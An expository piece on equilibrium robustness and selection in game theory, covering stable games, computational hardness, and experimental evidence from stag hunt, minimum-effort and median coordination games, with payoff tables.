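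In a stable game, approximate equilibria are close to exact ones. Suppose each player uses only actions whose payoffs are within ε of the best. If we raise the payoff of each of these actions by the amount it falls short, they all become best replies. The approximate equilibrium is therefore an exact equilibrium of a nearby game, and stability means that the equilibria of nearby games are close to equilibria of the original.

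When two players have n actions each, a general method finds an approximate equilibrium with error ε by trying mixtures of about (log n)/ε² actions. Balcan and Braverman showed that smaller mixtures are enough in stable games, which shortens the search. The gain is greatest when the equilibria move at most roughly in proportion to the change in payoffs. The error can then be as small as 1/n, and the search still takes only slightly more than polynomial time. For two-player games in general, reaching this accuracy is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

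Their condition covers all of a game's equilibria, including mixed ones. Knowing only that one pure equilibrium has a positive margin does not make it easier to find in a network. If a fast method could find a strict equilibrium in every anti-coordination game that has one, we could run it on any network and check whether the result was strict, which would answer the NP-complete question.

*A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) argues that the hard cases of congestion games are "fragile". When the costs are subject to random noise, improving moves reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time on average.

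Noise in the payoffs does not make it easy to find the largest margin in anti-coordination games. Without noise, the largest margin is either zero or at least 1. If every payoff may be off by up to 0.4, it is at most 0.4 in the first case and at least 0.6 in the second. Anyone who could find the most robust equilibrium of the noisy game could therefore still distinguish the two cases and answer the NP-complete question.

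## Do people play the more robust equilibrium?

A robust equilibrium can still be a poor prediction of what people do. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the stag hunt, a symmetric two-player game with two actions and two strict equilibria, one of which gives both players a higher payoff. The action played in the higher-payoff equilibrium is called stag, and the other is called hare. The risky-or-safe game and Aumann's game are both stag hunts.

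In many stag hunts, a player who deviates alone loses less at the stag equilibrium, which pays more, than at the hare equilibrium. In these games, payoff dominance selects stag, while the margin and risk dominance both select hare.

### The same best replies with larger or smaller losses

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck published a stag hunt experiment in 2001. They divided 192 people into 24 groups of eight. Each group played one of three games for 75 rounds, with players paired at random each round.

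| | Large losses | Medium losses | Small losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both choose stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Payoff for stag against hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff for hare against stag | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Payoff if both choose hare | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Margin of the stag equilibrium | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Margin of the hare equilibrium | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Players who chose hare in round 75 | 95% | 75% | 56% |

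In all three games, stag is a best reply only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 0.8. Risk dominance and the p-dominance thresholds depend only on best replies, so they can't explain why the final choices differed so much.

The games differ in how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. Battalio and colleagues added up a player's losses from deviating at each of the two equilibria and called the sum the optimisation premium. It is 50, 25 and 15 in the three games. If a share q of the group chooses stag, the average payoff from hare minus that from stag is the premium times (0.8 − q). When 60 per cent choose stag, a player therefore earns 10 more on average by choosing hare in the game with a premium of 50, but only 3 more in the game with a premium of 15.

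The opening choices did not differ significantly between the games. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) reports that, on average, about 62 per cent of players started with stag. Hare was therefore the better choice from the start, and the groups with more to gain from it moved towards it more decisively. We would expect this if people make mistakes less often when the loss in payoff is larger, as in logit choice.

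The margin does depend on the size of the losses, and it selects hare in all three games. But the payoffs at the equilibria also differ between the games. Two players who move together from hare to stag gain only 5 each in the game with large losses, compared with 33 in the game with small losses. Players may have chosen stag more often when losses were small because they stood to gain more from it.

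### Is it really the size of the losses?

Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen tested another explanation in 2012, with the same numbers of people, groups and rounds. They measured an action's risk by the range of its payoffs. In the game with large losses, hare gives 35 or 40 and stag gives 0 or 45, so hare's range is 5 and stag's is 45, a ratio of 11 per cent. In the game with small losses, the ranges are 30 and 45, a ratio of 67 per cent. Hare therefore looks much more like the safe choice in the game with large losses.

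They varied this ratio and the optimisation premium separately. When they cut the ratio from 0.67 to 0.25 and left the premium unchanged, players chose stag much less often. Raising the premium alone made no difference to how often players chose each action. Larger losses did make players more likely to choose a best reply and more responsive to what happened in earlier rounds, as Battalio and colleagues had also found. So the size of the losses seems to affect how closely people follow their incentives, but it may not explain the difference between 95 and 56 per cent.

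The ratio of the ranges doesn't explain everything either. Silva discusses two games from a 2022 experiment by Kendall that have the same ratio and the same deviation losses, 11 for leaving stag and 13 for leaving hare. The stag equilibrium's payoff is 1 point higher than the hare equilibrium's in the first game and about 71 points higher in the second. After 75 rounds, 50 per cent of players chose stag in the first game and 88 per cent in the second.

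No criterion that uses only deviation losses can account for this. The margins are 5.5 for stag and 6.5 for hare in both games, so the margin wrongly predicts hare in the second. Apart from a constant, the second game is the first with a bonus added: each player gets 70 more whenever the other chooses stag. The bonus doesn't change the best replies, as in the earlier argument against payoff dominance, but people seem to respond to it.

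People may play the more robust equilibrium because its robustness changes what they expect others to do. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, asked people to choose in many one-shot games, without feedback, and to report their beliefs about what others would do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each had a separate effect. People's beliefs accounted for most of the effect of payoff dominance, so most of those who chose stag because it paid more were choosing a best reply to what they expected others to do.

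Silva proposes a measure that combines the two considerations. First rescale the payoffs so that two stag players get 1 and a lone stag player gets 0. Let α be the payoff when both choose hare, and β the payoff for hare against stag. Stag's relative salience is then

[e / (e + e^α)] ÷ [e^α / (e^α + e^(1 − β))].

The numerator is larger when the stag equilibrium pays much more than the hare equilibrium, and the denominator is larger when a player would lose more by leaving hare than by leaving stag. The measure is 0.97 and 1.38 in Kendall's two games, and 0.80, 1.09 and 1.23 in the games with large, medium and small losses, which is the same order as the results in both experiments. It also predicted final choices better than its rivals in data from ten experiments, but those data include the games that motivated it, so it still needs to be tested on new games. On average, the share of stag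 choices stayed above 50 per cent only when the measure was above about 1.15, although the dividing line is supposed to be 1.

### Eight experiments and sixteen games

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 people and 18 payoff combinations. They describe each game by the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the largest probability of hare at which stag is still a best reply. This equals one minus stag's p-dominance threshold, so stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than one half.

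In the eighth round, stag was more common in games where its basin was larger. But the basin was between 1/5 and 1/3 in 72 per cent of the 18 games. Stag was risk-dominant in only two games, and most players chose it in those two. Where its basin was smaller than one half, the share choosing stag ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and in several groups everyone chose stag even though hare was risk-dominant.

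To cover a wider range, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment in which 70 people played 15 rounds, each with a new partner. In every round they played the same sixteen stag hunts, all shown on one screen. Each player got 90 if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare. The games differed only in the payoffs when one player chose stag and the other chose hare. The table shows the percentage who chose stag in each game in the last round, with bold marking the games where the stag equilibrium has the larger margin.

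| Loss from leaving stag | Loss from leaving hare: 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 50 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| **25** | **84** | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| **45** | **96** | **80** | **40** | 19 |
| **65** | **97** | **96** | **91** | **57** |

By this count, most players chose the more robust equilibrium's action in 14 of the 16 games. They split evenly in one of the other two. In the last, only 40 per cent chose stag, although its margin was slightly larger, at 22.5 against 20.

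Dal Bó and colleagues nevertheless concluded that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag. It isn't sufficient, as that last game shows, and the average can hide large differences between groups. In the game with losses of 65 and 50, more than 90 per cent of one group came to choose stag, but less than 20 per cent of another did. Risk dominance isn't necessary either, since whole groups settled on stag in some of the earlier experiments even though hare was risk-dominant.

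The size of stag's basin of attraction predicts more than a simple yes or no, but its effect is uneven. In the last round, a larger basin made little difference below one half and a great deal of difference above it. Basin size also doesn't fully explain the choices in the table. With losses of 5 and 20, stag's basin is only 0.2, yet half the players chose stag. With losses of 45 and 50, its basin is 0.47, but only 19 per cent did. A lone stag player gets 40 in the first game and 10 in the second, so players may have been trying to avoid a very low payoff. In the paper's estimates for the last round, an extra point of loss from leaving hare mattered nearly twice as much as one from leaving stag. Neither the margin nor risk dominance weights the two losses differently.

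Attitudes to risk don't seem to be the reason. In another version of the experiment, points were chances of winning $35, so 60 points meant a 60 per cent chance. A player who wants the best chance of winning should then maximise expected points. By the last round, these players' choices did not differ significantly from those of players who received money for their points.

### When players see only one game

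Many more people chose stag when Dal Bó and colleagues gave them just one of the sixteen games to play. With losses of 25 and 40, stag became more common over the rounds and reached high levels, whereas only 20 per cent had chosen it when the same game was one of sixteen. The payoffs and the number of rounds were the same, so no criterion based on the payoff table can explain the difference.

One possible reason is that people find sixteen games harder to think about. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues added three intermediate actions to the single game, each of which gave a new equilibrium if both players chose it. Players still chose stag and hare in nearly the same proportions, and few chose the new actions. Another possible reason is that the other games on the screen affect how people play each one. In the opening round, players were more likely to choose stag in a game if stag had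 a larger basin in the games displayed next to it. By the last round, this effect was no longer statistically significant.

The version with five actions is also informative about the margin, which falls when an action has a close substitute. We can work out the margins from the payoff tables:

| Losses in the original game | Stag's margin, two actions | Stag's margin, five actions | Hare's margin, two actions | Hare's margin, five actions |
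|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 30 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 25 and 40 | 12.5 | 3 | 20 | 5 |

The new actions cut every margin by about three quarters but had little effect on what people did. This suggests that the margin's absolute size is a poor guide to how reliably people will play an equilibrium. It doesn't count against using the margin to rank equilibria, because the order of stag and hare stayed the same.

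### Partners and experience

Across the ten experiments in Silva's data, the average share choosing stag fell from 61 per cent in the first round to 37 per cent in the last. But in 18 per cent of the sessions, at least four fifths of the players were still choosing stag at the end.

People choose stag more often when they expect to meet the same partner again. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) describes an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which 60 per cent of players chose stag in the first round if they would keep the same partner, and 30 per cent if they would change partners. Dal Bó and colleagues similarly found that, among earlier experiments where stag's basin was 0.2, stag was more common when the same two people could expect to meet more often.

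Fixed partners make the results harder to compare with the theory. A player can choose stag now, accept a low payoff and hope that the partner follows in the next round. The payoff table for a single round leaves out this possible benefit, so it overstates what the player loses by leaving the hare equilibrium.

Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio found unusually high rates of stag in a 75-round experiment. Two players who both chose stag got 1 each, and a player who chose it alone got 0. Hare paid x whatever the other player did, and x took a new random value between 0 and 1 each round. Stag has the larger margin when x is below one half, and hare does when x is above it. In the last ten rounds, nearly everyone chose stag when x was below one half, but about 90 per cent also chose it when x was above one half.

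The players stayed in groups of eight, so they met each other repeatedly. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that this built trust, and that the changing payoffs led people to look for a general principle instead of relying on experience with one game. If so, they settled on payoff dominance. The experiment resembles a global game, where theory predicts the risk-dominant choice, but the players knew each value of x exactly, so the theory's chain of doubts did not apply.

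Talking beforehand can also help players coordinate on stag. Cooper and colleagues used a game in which hare always gave a payoff of 800, while stag gave 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, only about 3 per cent of players chose stag by the end. When both players could send a message first, coordination failure disappeared. Clark, Kay and Sefton later found some support for Aumann's doubts about promises to play stag, in a game like Aumann's own.

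Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag are also more likely to cooperate in games that repeat indefinitely. They suggest that some people are less affected by uncertainty about what others will do. Two groups with the same payoffs could therefore reach different equilibria because one started with more of these people.

### Larger groups

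With more players, the margin may not select anything. In a well-known game that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested in 1990, each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 and gets

0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.1 × (own number).

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. If all choose 7, each gets 1.30, and if all choose 1, each gets 0.70. A player who goes one step below the others saves 0.1 but loses 0.2 because the minimum falls, for a net loss of 0.1. A player who goes one step above them also loses 0.1. The smallest deviation loss is therefore 0.1 at all seven equilibria, and they all have a margin of 0.05.

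People didn't treat the equilibria as equally good. Devetag and Ortmann report that groups of 14 to 16 players quickly moved to the one where everyone chooses 1, and that later experiments repeated this result. This is what the game's potential function predicts. One such function is 0.2 times the lowest number minus 0.1 times the sum of all the numbers. If all n players choose k, it equals 0.1k(2 − n), so with more than two players it is highest when everyone chooses 1. That equilibrium is therefore also robust to incomplete information. The margin doesn't reflect the danger of a single low number because, as in the earlier game with ten players, it is based on only one deviation at a time.

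With two players, the potential is the same at all seven equilibria, so it doesn't select one either. Pairs who stayed together reached 7, but players who kept changing partners did not.

The margin predicts play better in a version of the game where choosing a number above the minimum costs nothing. A player can then raise their number without loss at every equilibrium except the one where everyone chooses 7. That is the only equilibrium with a positive margin, and groups quickly moved to it.

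In a related game, the payoff depends on the group's median instead of its minimum. In a group of nine, all seven equilibria have a margin of 0.025, so they tie again. The groups tended to stay near the median of their first round. Which equilibrium they played depended on their experience, as it would in a learning process with too few mistakes to leave its starting point.

### Games where the margin and risk dominance disagree

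The margin and risk dominance agree in every symmetric two-by-two game, including stag hunts, so we need an asymmetric two-by-two game to test which criterion people follow.

Cabrales, García-Fontes and Motta (2000), in *Risk dominance selects the leader*, ran an experiment on an asymmetric game from a model in which two firms choose product quality and then prices. The players preferred different equilibria, as Row and Column do in the two-by-two example. Risk dominance predicted their choices better when their positions were more unequal. The experiment was not designed to compare risk dominance with the margin.

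An experiment using the two-by-two example could compare the margin directly with risk dominance. Paying both players money at the same rate would put their losses in the same unit, which removes one objection to comparing those losses. The experimenter could then raise Row's payoff at (Up, Left) from 3 to 10 and leave everything else unchanged. The margin would favour (Down, Right) throughout, while risk dominance would switch to (Up, Left) at a payoff of 4. If Column players chose Left more often as Row's payoff rose, they would be responding to something the margin leaves out.
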